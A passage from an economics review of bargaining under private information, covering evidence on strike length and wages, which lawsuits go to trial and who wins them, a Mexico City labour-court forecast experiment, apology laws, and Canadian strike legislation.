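The concession schedule is the relation between how long a strike lasts and the wage that ends it. In *Strikes, Wages and Private Information*, McConnell (1987) estimated it from about 3,000 American contracts signed between 1970 and 1981. She measured pay as the average real wage the two sides could expect over the life of the contract, and allowed for lasting differences between firm-union pairs, the general trend in wages, and recent settlements in the same industry. The real wage was about 3% lower after a 100-day strike than after no strike. Cramton and Tracy cite the same figure from the version McConnell published in 1989.

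For a strike of 27 days, the median length, this means wages fall by about 0.8%. Some firms can still gain from a strike even when the concession is this small. Suppose the wage bill is 100 a day and the contract lasts 2.7 years, the average in Cramton and Tracy's data. A firm that waits 100 days saves 3 a day for the remaining 885 days, or about 2,650. If production stops during the strike, waiting is worthwhile only for a firm that would have earned less than about 27 a day after wages. Firms with higher profits should settle at once, as in the theory.

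Card looked for the same fall in Canadian manufacturing and did not find it. The full sample contains 2,258 contracts from 1964 to 1985, signed by 299 pairs of firms and unions. Strikes preceded 22% of the contracts and lasted 54 days on average. Card compared each pair's contracts with its own earlier ones, so a firm that always pays well could not distort the result. The wage was unrelated to whether there had been a strike, and the estimated effect of a strike's length changed sign depending on how Card forecast inflation. The largest effect was for strikes of 45 to 89 days, which seemed to raise wages by 0.7%, with a standard error of 0.4.

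McConnell's schedule implies that wages fall by about 2% for a strike in the middle of that range, which is hard to reconcile with Card's estimate. But most of the Canadian estimates are too imprecise to rule out the fall of about 1% that Card's model predicts.

One possible reason the two studies disagree is that each may have missed different influences on wages. If workers have better jobs available elsewhere, they can win higher wages and strike more, which would hide any tendency for wages to fall as strikes lengthen. If a firm is known to be doing well, it should pay more and have fewer strikes, which would make wages seem to fall with strikes even if no firm won a concession by waiting. The first omission could explain Card's result, and the second could explain McConnell's. Card tried to allow for the first by adding recent strike rates elsewhere and unofficial strikes under the previous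 contract, but the results barely changed.

Differences between the countries may matter too. Canadian law required mediation before a strike, and *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) found that labour policy substantially influenced strikes and wages there. Statistical methods can also produce spurious results. An earlier Canadian study by Craig Riddell found that wages rose with strikes, but Robert Lacroix later traced that result to how Riddell had controlled for changes over time. Card notes that this cannot explain McConnell's finding, because McConnell controlled for each year separately.

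Holdouts are another possible reason. Cramton and Tracy's model predicts higher wages after strikes than after holdouts, because a union strikes only if it expects to gain enough to cover the extra cost. If Canadian unions make the same choice, the contracts signed without a strike include many low settlements reached after a holdout, and comparing them with strike settlements would hide some of the fall in wages. Holdouts cannot be the full explanation, because wages should still have been lower after the longest strikes than after the shortest, and Card found no such pattern.

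McConnell's result fits both screening and signalling, and Cramton and Tracy's signalling model can reproduce it. When they set the model's parameters to match the 14% gap between union and non-union wages, it also produced a fall in wages of about 3% per 100 days of strike. Card's result counts against a model in which only the firm has private information and strikes reveal it at a steady cost, but it counts much less against private information in general. If the firm is also learning how long the workers can last, a long strike may push the wage up, which could offset the fall. Strike costs that rise with time could also weaken the link between strike length and wages.

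Some of Card's other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory than the missing schedule. When the prices of an industry's products rose, its workers won higher wages, as expected if firms had more to share. Strikes also became more common, although firms with more to lose should have had fewer. An unofficial strike during one contract raised the chance of a strike over the next contract by about 16 percentage points but had no effect on the wage. This looks more like the result of lasting bad relations than of a union trying to find out about profits.

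### Good times, bad times and the cost of striking

Strikes tend to be more frequent but shorter when the economy is doing well. In Tracy's data, local employment 4% above trend raised the chance of a strike by about 5 percentage points and shortened strikes by about two weeks. Card found fewer strikes when unemployment was high and shorter ones when industry output was high. Alan Harrison and Mark Stewart had already found that Canadian manufacturing strikes ended sooner when industrial production was higher.

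The simple models of Tracy and Card do not easily explain why strikes are both more common and shorter in good times, because in both models whatever makes strikes more likely also makes them longer. Part of the explanation is that strikes become more attractive than holdouts in good times, so there can be more strikes without more disputes. That does not explain why the strikes are shorter. A plausible reason is that an employer with full order books loses more from each day of a strike. The models leave this out because they assume that the cost of a strike stays in fixed proportion to what the two sides are dividing.

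Tracy tried to separate the two sides' costs. A strong local economy helps strikers find temporary work, while a strong industry increases what both sides lose by stopping production. As expected, strikes were more common when the local economy was strong and less common when the industry was strong. When industry employment was 5% above its trend, the chance of a strike was nearly 2 percentage points lower. Cramton and Tracy did not reproduce this in their longer sample. Between 1970 and 1981, strikes were more common when industry employment was above its trend, and local employment made no clear difference to strikes, though higher local employment did increase disputes over the full period, 1970 to 1989.

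Other evidence on costs is also mixed. Tracy found that strikes were about 8 percentage points less likely in industries where workers had one standard deviation more experience. Experienced workers have more skills that are worth most in their current job, so a strike should waste more. But experience was measured only for whole industries, so the result may reflect other differences between industries, and a second measure from 1979 showed no clear effect. Changes in inventories before the negotiations also made no difference in Tracy's data, although the joint-cost theory predicts more strikes when inventories are high.

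Cramton and Tracy's model gives a reason to doubt that expensive disputes should be short. In the model, a firm that waits another day loses some profit but gets a lower wage. If a dispute becomes a hundred times as costly, both the loss and the gain grow a hundredfold, so the firm waits just as long. Strikes and holdouts have similar median lengths, 27 and 32 days, which fits this prediction, since a strike costs far more per day. But holdouts are almost five times as common as strikes, as the joint-cost theory predicts. Cost therefore seems to affect which kind of dispute a union chooses more than how long the dispute lasts.

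## Lawsuits: which cases go to trial, and who wins them

If hidden facts or mistaken forecasts determine which lawsuits settle, the cases that reach trial should differ from the ones that don't. Settled cases usually leave little on record, but a few researchers have found some that left more.

### Settled cases of known strength

In a 2007 study that Klerman and Lee call perhaps the best test of selection, David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to read insurers' files on malpractice claims and decide whether each claim involved a medical error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If there were 100 claims of each kind, 33 would go to trial, and 23 of those would involve no error.

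The screening model predicts this pattern if doctors know more than patients about the quality of the treatment. But a doctor who could lose patients as well as pay damages has a strong reason to settle the cases that look worst, even if the patient knows just as much about the treatment. The files are therefore good evidence of selection, but they offer little evidence about its cause.

Klerman found an older source in thirteenth-century England, where people could prosecute crimes privately and settle with the accused. Judges later began to disregard these settlements and take a jury's verdict anyway. At first the parties did not expect this, so the records include verdicts on cases they had settled. The verdicts differed sharply, with figures of 82% for unsettled cases and 37% for settled ones.

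Klerman and Lee describe these figures as the shares of defendants found guilty, but they are probably the shares found not guilty. Their own review says that prosecutors won few of the cases that did not settle, and *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) reports that strong prosecutions were more likely to settle. If the figures are the shares found not guilty, the medieval result matches the medical one, and the weaker claims were the ones that did not settle.

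The New York records point the other way. Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the winnings must file a statement when a case ends, including the amount of any settlement. Helland and colleagues studied 292,689 cases from 2004 to 2013. The average settlement was $89,168 and the average court award was $92,534, counting each defeat as zero. Plaintiffs won only 29% of the cases decided in court, but the winners received $315,187 on average. The distribution of settlements also resembled the distribution of awards after the researchers multiplied each winner's award by 29%.

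The simplest explanation is that the cases that went to trial were much like the ones that settled. Helland and colleagues model this in a companion paper. The two sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning but make separate errors about the size of the award. Suppose the chance is 50% and the true award is 100. The plaintiff expects an award of 130, the defendant expects 70, and each expects a trial to cost it a tenth of the award it predicts. The plaintiff will accept no less than 52 and the defendant will pay no more than 42, so they go to trial. They would still go to trial if every amount were ten times larger, so large and small cases are equally likely to be tried in the model.

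The New York result calls for caution for two reasons. First, a few enormous awards dominate the averages, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $10,800, so a true gap of $20,000 could easily go undetected. Second, the records show what a case was worth but not how strong it was. A case that settled for $29,000 could have had a 29% chance of winning $100,000 or a 58% chance of winning $50,000. Studdert and Mello's experts assessed strength directly, so their result and the New York result can both be right.

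Selection effects may also work in opposite directions and cancel out. Helland and colleagues show that the simplest signalling model fits their data badly, predicting an average settlement of $2 and a settlement rate below 1%. But if the plaintiff has better information in some cases and the defendant in others, both screening and signalling models can reproduce the New York figures, as long as a trial costs each side no more than about 14% of the award. They conclude that even these unusually rich data cannot rule out any of the standard models. Other evidence mostly favours selection. Leandra Lederman, for instance, found that American tax disputes were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake.

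### Do plaintiffs win half of their trials?

Priest and Klein's 50% is wrong as a description of how often plaintiffs actually win. Klerman and Lee report that nearly every study that checks the figure finds a different rate. Plaintiffs won 80% of the Japanese judgments over fatal car accidents that Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato examined, as Chang and Hubbard note in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (2018). The rate also changes over time. In *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (2019), Lahav and Siegelman found that plaintiffs won almost 70% of the cases that American federal courts decided in the third quarter of 1985 and only about 30% of those decided in 2017. These figures include cases decided without a trial, but such a large drop makes it hard to believe that selection was holding the win rate near any fixed level.

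Priest and Klein predicted a 50% plaintiff win rate only for parties who have equal stakes and can forecast verdicts almost perfectly. A fairer test of their theory is whether the win rate gets closer to half as trials become rarer. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared judges and types of case in the federal courts. He found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about 10% of cases were tried, but that win rates were often far from half where trials were common.

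Waldfogel then used the model to estimate which conditions would produce the observed trial and win rates. The estimates imply that defendants have more at stake in tort cases (claims for injuries and other harm), that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property cases, and that tort verdicts are the hardest to predict. These conclusions depend on the model being right. Under the model, a low plaintiff win rate in tort trials implies that defendants have more at stake, but the rate would be just as low if defendants instead knew more than plaintiffs.

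Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, made the test less circular. For six types of case, they gathered separate evidence on the legal standard, the parties' uncertainty and their relative stakes, and compared it with the values that would make the model fit the trial and win rates. The two sets agreed for four of the six types. The model could explain the other two if plaintiffs were more uncertain than defendants. This is a respectable result for such a simple model, but its explanation of those two types relies on the starting point of Bebchuk's rival model, that the plaintiff knows less than the defendant.

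Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller tried to explain why plaintiffs' win rates deviate from 50%. According to Klerman and Lee, plaintiffs won 3.8% less often in their data when defendants had more at stake, as Priest and Klein predicted, but the evidence was borderline. Most of the other explanations they tested also helped to predict win rates, including one side having better information, disputes over the amount of damages instead of liability, and lawyers whose interests differed from their clients'. With this many causes, a researcher can nearly always find one to explain a win rate that doesn't fit.

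The kinds of dispute that people bring to court also affect win rates. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue studied employment discrimination suits, expecting workers to bring weaker cases in recessions, when a dismissed worker has more trouble finding another job. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, which would not have happened if selection removed every effect of case quality. Win rates also vary with the judge's race and gender and the president who appointed them, although litigants who knew their judge's leanings could have allowed for them when they bargained. So selection removes only part of the effect of case strength on win rates.

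Eisenberg and Farber (1997), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, attribute a similar effect to differences among plaintiffs. They assume that individuals vary more than companies in how burdensome they find suing, so some individuals will pursue claims that a company would not. In more than 200,000 federal suits, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than companies and won less often. Differences in trial rates and win rates can therefore reflect who sues, even if everyone bargains in the same way.

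### Half a million cases in Taiwan

Most tests of these theories use American federal cases. Chang and Hubbard instead used 476,709 civil cases from Taiwan, where only 24% settled and plaintiffs won at least part of their claim in about six out of seven judgments. They grouped the cases by court, procedure, subject and year, and tested whether groups with higher settlement rates had win rates closer to 50%. When they excluded debt collection cases, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a win rate about 1.2 points closer to 50%. They found no such relation among claims worth more than $75,000.

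Chang and Hubbard see this as support for Priest and Klein, but some of the relation may come from defendants who never respond to the suit. The court then gives judgment for the plaintiff by default, which raises the plaintiffs' win rate and lowers the settlement rate. Suppose that when defendants respond, 40% of cases settle and plaintiffs win 60% of the judgments. If half of all defendants don't respond, the settlement rate drops to 20% and the win rate rises to 85%. Even with no change in how the parties bargain, the win rate is closer to half when more cases settle.

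Defaults are common in Taiwan, ending about 70% of debt cases and 17% of others. When Chang and Hubbard include debt collection, the effect of a 10-point rise in settlement is 2.2 points, almost twice as large as when they exclude it. We would expect this if defaults were responsible for part of the effect. Chang and Hubbard's calculation allows for average differences between subjects, courts and procedures, which should remove some of the problem but probably not all.

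Larger claims settled less often, so on Priest and Klein's reasoning their win rate should have been further from half, but it was closer. Chang and Hubbard suggest that plaintiffs bring weak claims only when a lot of money is at stake. If a lawsuit costs 10, a claim for 20 is worth bringing only if the chance of winning is above 50%, but a claim for 200 needs only a chance above 5%. This explanation makes sense for cases in their first court, but it doesn't explain why appeals show a different pattern. It also means that decisions about whether to sue can move win rates towards half before any bargaining over a settlement begins.

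### Few trials, but not so many settlements

Defenders of the 50% prediction can reply that real courts are not close enough to the limit for the prediction to apply. Priest and Klein thought courts were close enough because they put the settlement rate at 99%, but every settlement rate in the table is lower. The figures for Taiwan come from Chang and Hubbard, and the rest come from Helland and colleagues.

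| Cases | Settled | Other endings |
|---|---|---|
| Two American federal district courts | 58% and 72% | About 13% decided on motions, without a trial |
| American car insurance claims, 1962 | 64% | 32% ended with no payment and no trial, 4% went to trial |
| New York contingent-fee cases, 2004–13 | 84% | 13% abandoned, 1% decided by a court |
| Taiwanese civil cases | 24% | 76% ended in a judgment |

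A motion asks the judge to rule on a point before trial, for example by dismissing a claim that has no basis in law. Cases that end on a motion, or because the plaintiff gives up, are not settlements. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers, who collected the federal figures, had to infer many settlements from voluntary withdrawals, so the figures probably overstate how often cases settle. They classed fewer than 1% of cases as abandoned, which Helland and colleagues consider unrealistically low.

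Klerman and Lee estimate that the settlement rate is two-thirds in the United States, but report that it is often 20% or lower in other countries. They infer that litigants' forecasts are much less accurate than Priest and Klein believed, so a prediction about what happens when forecasts are nearly perfect has little bearing on real courts.

Three-quarters of Taiwanese cases end in a judgment, which is more than Priest and Klein's model allows. In the model, the plaintiff is the less optimistic side in half of all disputes, and those disputes settle whenever a settlement saves money. So at most half of disputes can go to trial, however bad the forecasts are. Either both sides in Taiwan must usually be too hopeful, or many of the judgments, such as defaults, must not result from failed bargaining. Court records also leave out disputes settled before anyone sued, and in New York almost half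 of all cases ended before a lawsuit.

If abandoned cases are left out, 98.5% of the New York cases settled, which puts that court system near the limit. Yet plaintiffs there won 29% of the judgments, not half. This could be because defendants had more at stake or better information. A high settlement rate also doesn't prove that the parties forecast accurately, since people may settle because a trial costs too much. *Narrower Door to Approach the 50%*, a study of Chinese commercial lawsuits, separates these two reasons for settling. When cost keeps disputes out of court, the ones that still get there tend to have fairly predictable outcomes, and plaintiffs' win rate can stay far from half.

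### Hidden facts or honest misjudgement?

Waldfogel compared the two views in 1998. He found that win rates at trial moved towards 50% as trials became rarer, which is what should happen if both sides make chance errors. If one side had private information, the rates should have moved towards 0% or 100%. But in cases that judges decided before trial, the results were lopsided, with either plaintiffs or defendants winning most of the time, which Waldfogel took as a sign of private information early in a suit. He explains the difference by arguing that early rulings and settlements remove both the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving the doubtful cases for trial.

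This fits how American lawsuits work. Before trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, which is called discovery. If discovery reveals most of the hidden facts, the disputes that remain should be those in which the two sides see the same evidence and still disagree.

Although one-sided early rulings are consistent with private information, they would occur even if neither party had any. The defendant always wins when a judge grants a motion to dismiss the whole case, and the plaintiff usually wins when the defendant defaults by failing to respond. Plaintiffs will therefore have a low early win rate in types of lawsuit with many dismissals and a high one in types with many defaults.

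The moderate win rates at trial are also ambiguous evidence. Suppose defendants have private information in half of the disputes that reach trial and win 90% of them, while plaintiffs have it in the other half and also win 90%. Plaintiffs then win half of all trials, even though every trial results from private information. Waldfogel's comparison counts against private information as the explanation only if the same side tends to be better informed within each type of case.

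Taiwan offers a tougher test because it has no American-style discovery. Lawyers there told Chang and Hubbard that they still try not to present evidence until they have to, so private information should last longer and have more influence on who wins. Yet win rates moved towards half as settlement rose. Chang and Hubbard therefore reject the prediction, from models in which one side has all the private information, that win rates would move away from half. Their result does not reject Klerman and colleagues' model of overlapping knowledge.

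Chang and Hubbard also compared tort cases, where only the defendant may know how much care it took, with contract, trademark and labour cases, where both sides can usually see what happened. Win rates in tort cases were about 4 percentage points further from 50%, which fits the idea that private information distorts which cases go to trial. But the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win, so it is too sensitive to how wins are counted to support either view.

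Farber and White (1991), in *Medical malpractice*, examined claims against a single hospital and had a direct measure of the quality of care each patient received. This provides stronger evidence of hidden facts than inferring them from win rates. Quality had a very large effect on whether the hospital's side ended up liable. The data fitted a model in which patients, when they sue, know little about whether there was negligence. They sue partly to find out, then drop the case if negligence looks unlikely and otherwise settle.

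In malpractice cases, the doctor seems to know more than the patient at the start, but the patient learns much of what the doctor knew during the lawsuit. This explains why patients file so many suits that they later drop. It explains trials less well, because they happen after the patient has learned this information. Together with Waldfogel's results, the malpractice evidence suggests that hidden facts matter most early in a dispute and honest disagreement matters more by the time of trial. The evidence about hidden facts is better, because Farber and White measured the hidden fact, while none of these studies measured what the two sides believed just before trial.

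### How much of this is about uncertainty?

The best-supported result about settlement rates is that, within each type of court procedure in Taiwan, cases settled less often as claims grew. Most lawyers there charge a flat fee that depends on the procedure, so a larger claim makes going to court cheaper relative to what the plaintiff could win. Outside debt collection, doubling the claim lowered the settlement rate by about one percentage point. Priest and Klein's model and Bebchuk's both predict such a fall, so the result supports what the two views share, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the parties become less uncertain.

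To measure the effect of uncertainty, a researcher would need a measure of the parties' uncertainty that was not inferred from whether they settled. Waldfogel's estimate that tort verdicts are less predictable won't do, because it comes from the trial and win rates that uncertainty is supposed to explain. Siegelman and Waldfogel have separate evidence of uncertainty, but it covers only six types of case, which also differ in their stakes and legal standards.

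Farber and White, who also examined the hospital claims, tested the effect of early information more directly in *A Comparison of Formal and Informal Dispute Resolution in Medical Malpractice*. They looked at patients who could use a complaint process to learn about the quality of their care before deciding whether to sue. If early information prevented breakdowns, disputes that began as complaints should have ended differently from those that began as lawsuits. After allowing for observable differences, they found no significant difference in how many disputes the patients dropped, settled or took to a verdict. They still judged the process worthwhile as an inexpensive way for patients to learn whether there had been negligence. But patients chose whether to complain or sue, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't show.

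Even a reliable comparison of trial rates could mislead, because information also affects who sues. Suppose 100 patients sue without knowing whether their doctors were negligent. Fifty learn that their care was good and drop their cases, 40 settle and 10 go to trial, so the trial rate is 10%. If the hospital had convinced those 50 earlier that their care was good, they would not have sued. The same 10 trials would come from 50 lawsuits, and the trial rate would be 20%.

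## Field trials and reforms that gave the parties more information

Between 2016 and 2018, economists in Mexico City gave a randomly chosen group of people in labour disputes a forecast of how their case would end. Because the choice was random, this group probably differed from the people who got no forecast only in what they knew, which comparing strike or court records cannot ensure. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) describes three rounds of this trial at the city's labour court.

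Nearly all of the court's cases come from dismissed workers claiming severance pay. The law entitles them to at least 90 days' wages, but workers collected money in only 24% of the cases that a judge decided, and a judgment took more than two years on average. Both sides had good reason to settle, but only about 55% of cases settled, compared with 80% of similar cases in the United States and 90% in Sweden.

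The forecast fitted on one sheet of paper. The researchers calculated it from finished cases (about 5,000 in the later rounds) and details of the worker's own claim, such as pay, hours and length of service. In the first round, the sheet listed the probability of each outcome, the average payment for each, and the legal minimum. A sample sheet shows a legal entitlement of about 44,100 pesos and an expected payment of about 18,700. An assistant spent around five minutes explaining the figures.

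The first round covered hearings at any stage of a case, and the second covered only first hearings. In both, the researchers gave a sheet to everyone who attended a hearing in the forecast group. In the third round, they gave the forecast to about half of the dismissed workers who had come to the court for advice and had not yet hired a lawyer.

| Round | Cases | Settled without the forecast | Increase with it (percentage points) | Standard error |
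|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings at any stage | 636 | 6% on the same day | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| First hearings | 1,096 | 16% on the same day | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Workers without a lawyer | 1,927 | 39% within two months | 6.4 | 2.7 |

On its own, the second result could be due to chance, but it is close to the first. In a separate test, a leaflet urging people to use the court's conciliators had no effect, so the forecast probably worked because of the information it contained and not because it drew attention to settling.

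### Why the worker had to be there

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings and left the rest to their lawyers. When the worker was there, 23% of cases settled that day without the forecast and about 38% with it. When only the lawyer was there, the forecast raised the settlement rate by 1.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Enrique Seira says in *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies, that he had not expected this.

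Workers who attend may be more willing to settle anyway. The court assigns hearing times at random, and workers turn up more often at the start and end of the session. The researchers used this variation to account for differences in willingness to settle, and the result barely changed.

The most likely explanation is that lawyers did not pass the forecast on. A private lawyer at this court typically charges about 2,000 pesos to file a case and takes 30% of what the worker recovers. The fee makes weak cases worth filing for the lawyer. In about 40% of past cases filed by private lawyers, the worker lost money after paying the fee.

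Even with the 30% share, the lawyer and the client can want different things. Suppose a case has a 40% chance of bringing in 100 in two years, and the firm offers 20 today. The median worker in the researchers' survey discounted the future by 50% a year, so the case is worth about 18 to that worker, who should take the offer. A lawyer who discounts by 10% a year values the same case at about 33 and would rather wait. The typical lawyer in the survey also had more than 30 cases in progress, and so can bear the risk more easily than the client.

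The forecast raised the same-day settlement rate by about 20 percentage points when the worker was present and had a private lawyer. It had no clear effect for workers with public lawyers, who earn a fixed wage, but there were only 132 such cases. Court records from Taiwan also suggest that lawyers matter. *How Legal Representation Affects Case Outcomes* (Huang, 2008) examined more than 100,000 civil cases and found that settlement was least likely when both sides had a lawyer. This evidence is weaker because people are more likely to hire lawyers for disputes that are already hard to settle.

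It is less certain that the Mexican forecast produced settlements that would not have happened otherwise. About three and a half years later, 48% of the cases with a forecast had settled, against 41% of the rest. But half of the cases received the forecast in the first round and 70% in the second, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the rounds. When Sadka and colleagues allow for differences between the court's divisions, the lasting effect is about 9 percentage points where the worker had attended and −2 where the worker had not. The 9-point effect could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16), and because so few workers attended, the average effect over all cases is close to zero. Among workers who attended and had private lawyers, the lasting effect was larger, about 15 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a forecast can produce a settlement on the day, and moderate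 evidence that it prevents trials.

Most of the extra settlements were modest. The forecast had no clear effect on the average amount in pesos that workers received, though it did raise the amount for workers who had attended when the analysis gave less weight to the largest awards. In the third round, workers given the forecast were 7 percentage points less likely to report two months later that they had lacked money for food.

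### A hidden fact or a false hope?

The published version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), presents the result as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that reducing an information asymmetry reduces delay. This is loosely true, because the workers knew very little. Only 27% knew how many days' pay the law guaranteed them, and many could not say what they were claiming in their lawsuits.

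But the sheet did not reveal anything the firm was hiding. Some Mexican employers make new workers sign an undated letter of resignation, and some move their assets to avoid paying a judgment. A worker with a forecast still did not know whether their own employer would do either. In Bebchuk's screening model, the plaintiff already knows how strong such cases are on average and is unsure only about how strong this one is. The sheet gave the average, so that plaintiff would have learned nothing from it.

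The results fit divergent expectations better. In the first round, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average and the firms' lawyers put their own at 68%, while the forecast chance for workers was 41%. In the third round, the workers' average estimate started at 89% and fell by 6 points after they saw the sheet. Only 30% of them lowered their estimate. If the others kept theirs, those 30% came down by about 20 points on average, enough to settle a dispute in which the two sides were already fairly close.

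This evidence on beliefs comes from people who had not yet sued. In the first round, most of the parties left too quickly after the hearing for the researchers to ask them again, and in the second the researchers surveyed people only before the forecast. The second round also showed each side the figure most likely to worry it. The worker's sheet gave the share of workers who collected nothing in court, while the firm's sheet gave the average payment to workers who won. This resembles the experiment in which students listed the weaknesses in their own case, and a neutral forecast might have had less effect. But both sides saw the same sheet in the first round, and the effect was about as large.

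The workers' own lawyers may still have had information that the workers lacked. If the lawyers knew the true odds and kept quiet, the workers learned them from the sheet. In the first-round survey, however, the lawyers were as overoptimistic as the workers. Either they exaggerated to the researchers, or they believed in their cases and ignored the forecast, in which case they weren't hiding the true odds from their clients.

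Mexico's 2019 labour law, which one of the researchers helped to draft, requires the parties to meet a conciliator before a lawsuit. In January 2025 the team was preparing a new experiment at Mexico City's conciliation centre. Meanwhile, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) attempts more ambitious forecasting. It predicts how American cases will end, including whether they will settle, from the documents filed up to each point, and studies how the remaining uncertainty relates to settlement. It observes cases without changing what the litigants know, so it cannot show how they would respond to such a forecast.

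### Opening the files in Taiwan

Pretrial discovery is a closer test of private information because it can reveal facts that one side has kept to itself. Taiwan introduced a form of it in 2000. Huang (2009), in *Does Discovery Promote Settlement?*, used official data on more than 175,000 civil cases that ended between 1996 and 2006 and found that the settlement rate rose in every district court after the reform.

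The main difficulty is that the whole country changed its rules at once, leaving no courts without discovery for comparison. The rate kept rising over several years, which could also have happened because judges were pressing harder for settlements or the mix of cases was changing. It is also unclear how much information the reform released, since Taiwanese lawyers later told Chang and Hubbard that they still held evidence back for as long as they could. The study is consistent with the private-information view but does little to test it.

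Discovery may also affect settlement before it takes place. *The Optimal Extent of Discovery* (Bernhardt and Xu, 2014) proposes a model in which defendants with weak cases try to settle before discovery and those with strong cases wait until afterwards. Plaintiffs can then infer something about the case from the timing of an offer, and they reject fewer offers. Defendants with private information gain from limited discovery in this model, whereas forced disclosure costs them money in Sobel's model.

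### Apologies and medical errors

When a doctor admits a mistake, the patient learns the most important fact in a malpractice dispute. Doctors had long avoided apologising in case a court treated the apology as evidence of fault. Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia responded with laws that keep apologies out of court, hoping that patients who heard one would be less likely to sue and more likely to settle.

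McMichael and Van Horn, with W. Kip Viscusi, tested these laws in *Sorry Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of an insurer's claims data covering about 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, Newswise reports that the number of claims did not change, but claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits and payments more than doubled.

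The difference between the two groups of doctors suggests that private information was involved. A patient doesn't need an apology to recognise that a sponge left in the body is an error, but may have no idea that a doctor overlooked a symptom. In *The Failure of "Sorry"*, McMichael (2019) argues that a clumsy apology can alert a patient to malpractice they hadn't noticed, and advises doctors not to apologise without training.

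These estimates rest on only about 360 claims, since about 4% of some 9,000 doctors faced one, and a third of those claims never reached court. An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found the opposite for payments, which were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Ho and Liu's data cover many specialties but include only cases in which the doctor's side paid. If the laws led to additional small payments, the average would fall even if no patient received less. Together, the two studies don't settle how apology laws affect payments.

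Some hospitals not only apologise for an injury but also investigate it, explain what went wrong and offer compensation where they think they owe it. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviews studies of such programmes and of apology laws. Three of the four studies that counted claims reported both fewer claims and lower costs. But these programmes combine information with an apology and money, so a fall in claims does not show that the information was responsible. The hospitals that pioneered them were also unusual. McDonald's *Shattering the wall of silence* describes early adopters that insured themselves and employed their own medical staff, which would make it easier to settle quickly.

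Pennsylvania made disclosure mandatory in 2002, so hospitals there could not choose whether to adopt it. *Breaking the Silence* reports that the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change and that claims after a disclosure settled for much more than other claims. Patients may have bargained better once they knew the facts, or hospitals may have disclosed the worst injuries more often.

Sobel's prediction that disclosure makes trials less likely concerns two parties who already know they have a dispute. Telling the truth to a patient who suspects nothing can start a dispute. Disclosure may well be right, since the patient has lost something and deserves to know, but it also creates more negotiations that can fail.

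### Company figures in wage talks

Japanese firms often give unions confidential business information through joint consultation committees. Morishima (1991), in *Information Sharing and Collective Bargaining in Japan*, used a 1981 survey of these committees and found that where firms shared more information, wage talks were shorter and easier, and unions asked for and accepted smaller rises.

The private-information view predicts shorter talks but not lower wages at every firm, because a union that sees the books of a prosperous firm should ask for more. One explanation for lower wages is that firms share their figures mainly when the figures are bad. Another is that firms share them with unions they already get on with, which would have been easier to deal with anyway. The survey was not an experiment and cannot rule out either explanation. Morishima also notes that a similar American study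 found that sharing information strengthened the union's bargaining position. An American manager who read both studies might reasonably decide not to share the firm's figures, even if sharing them would save both sides the cost of a dispute.

### Conciliation and strike votes in Canada

Canadian provinces set most of their own labour law, so firms and unions in different provinces have bargained under different rules. Cramton and colleagues compared 4,340 private-sector negotiations between 1967 and 1993, each covering at least 500 workers. About 16% led to a strike. The table shows their estimates of how four kinds of law changed the risk of a strike.

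| Law | Change in the chance of a strike (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory conciliation by an official and a board | −3.7 | 5.3 |
| Ten-day cooling-off period before a strike | −0.8 | 4.3 |
| Compulsory vote of union members before a strike | −7.5 | 3.0 |
| Right to reopen the contract before it expires | −6.2 | 3.7 |

Conciliation is the closest of these to an information policy. An official meets both sides, and a board can then publish its own recommendation. Cramton and colleagues conclude that conciliation was largely ineffective, and suggest that parties who would benefit from it arrange it without a law. Their estimate is too imprecise to show that conciliation fails, since it is compatible with anything from a 14-point fall in the strike rate to a 7-point rise.

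Strike votes seem to have worked better, even though they give the union no information about the firm. They show the union's leaders what the members want, or stop leaders from calling a strike that most members oppose. As in Mexico, the information gap that mattered may have been between a party and its own representative. Cramton and colleagues estimate that the votes saved about 0.8 million Canadian dollars per negotiation.

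The timing of the laws weakens this result. Only three provinces introduced compulsory votes during the period, and the largest, Quebec, did so in April 1978, two months after it had banned firms from replacing strikers. The study associates that ban with 12 points more strikes, though with a standard error of almost 9, so it has to separate two opposite effects that began almost together. Dachis, Campolieti and Hebdon, in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements*, later used data from 1978 to 2008 and found no significant effect of bargaining laws on how often strikes occurred, although some laws affected their length and the wages that followed. Their sample begins in the year of Quebec's two reforms, so it contains almost no earlier data with which to compare their effects.

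## Laboratory bargaining with complete and incomplete information

In Mexico City, the researchers could choose who received a forecast, but not what the workers, firms and lawyers already knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter also sets what a deal is worth to each person and decides who sees which figures. If two groups bargain under the same rules and one has more information, any difference in how often they fail to agree must come from that information or from chance. But these experiments are less realistic, because most of the participants are students bargaining over a few dollars, and some have only seconds to do it.

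### Unequal prizes

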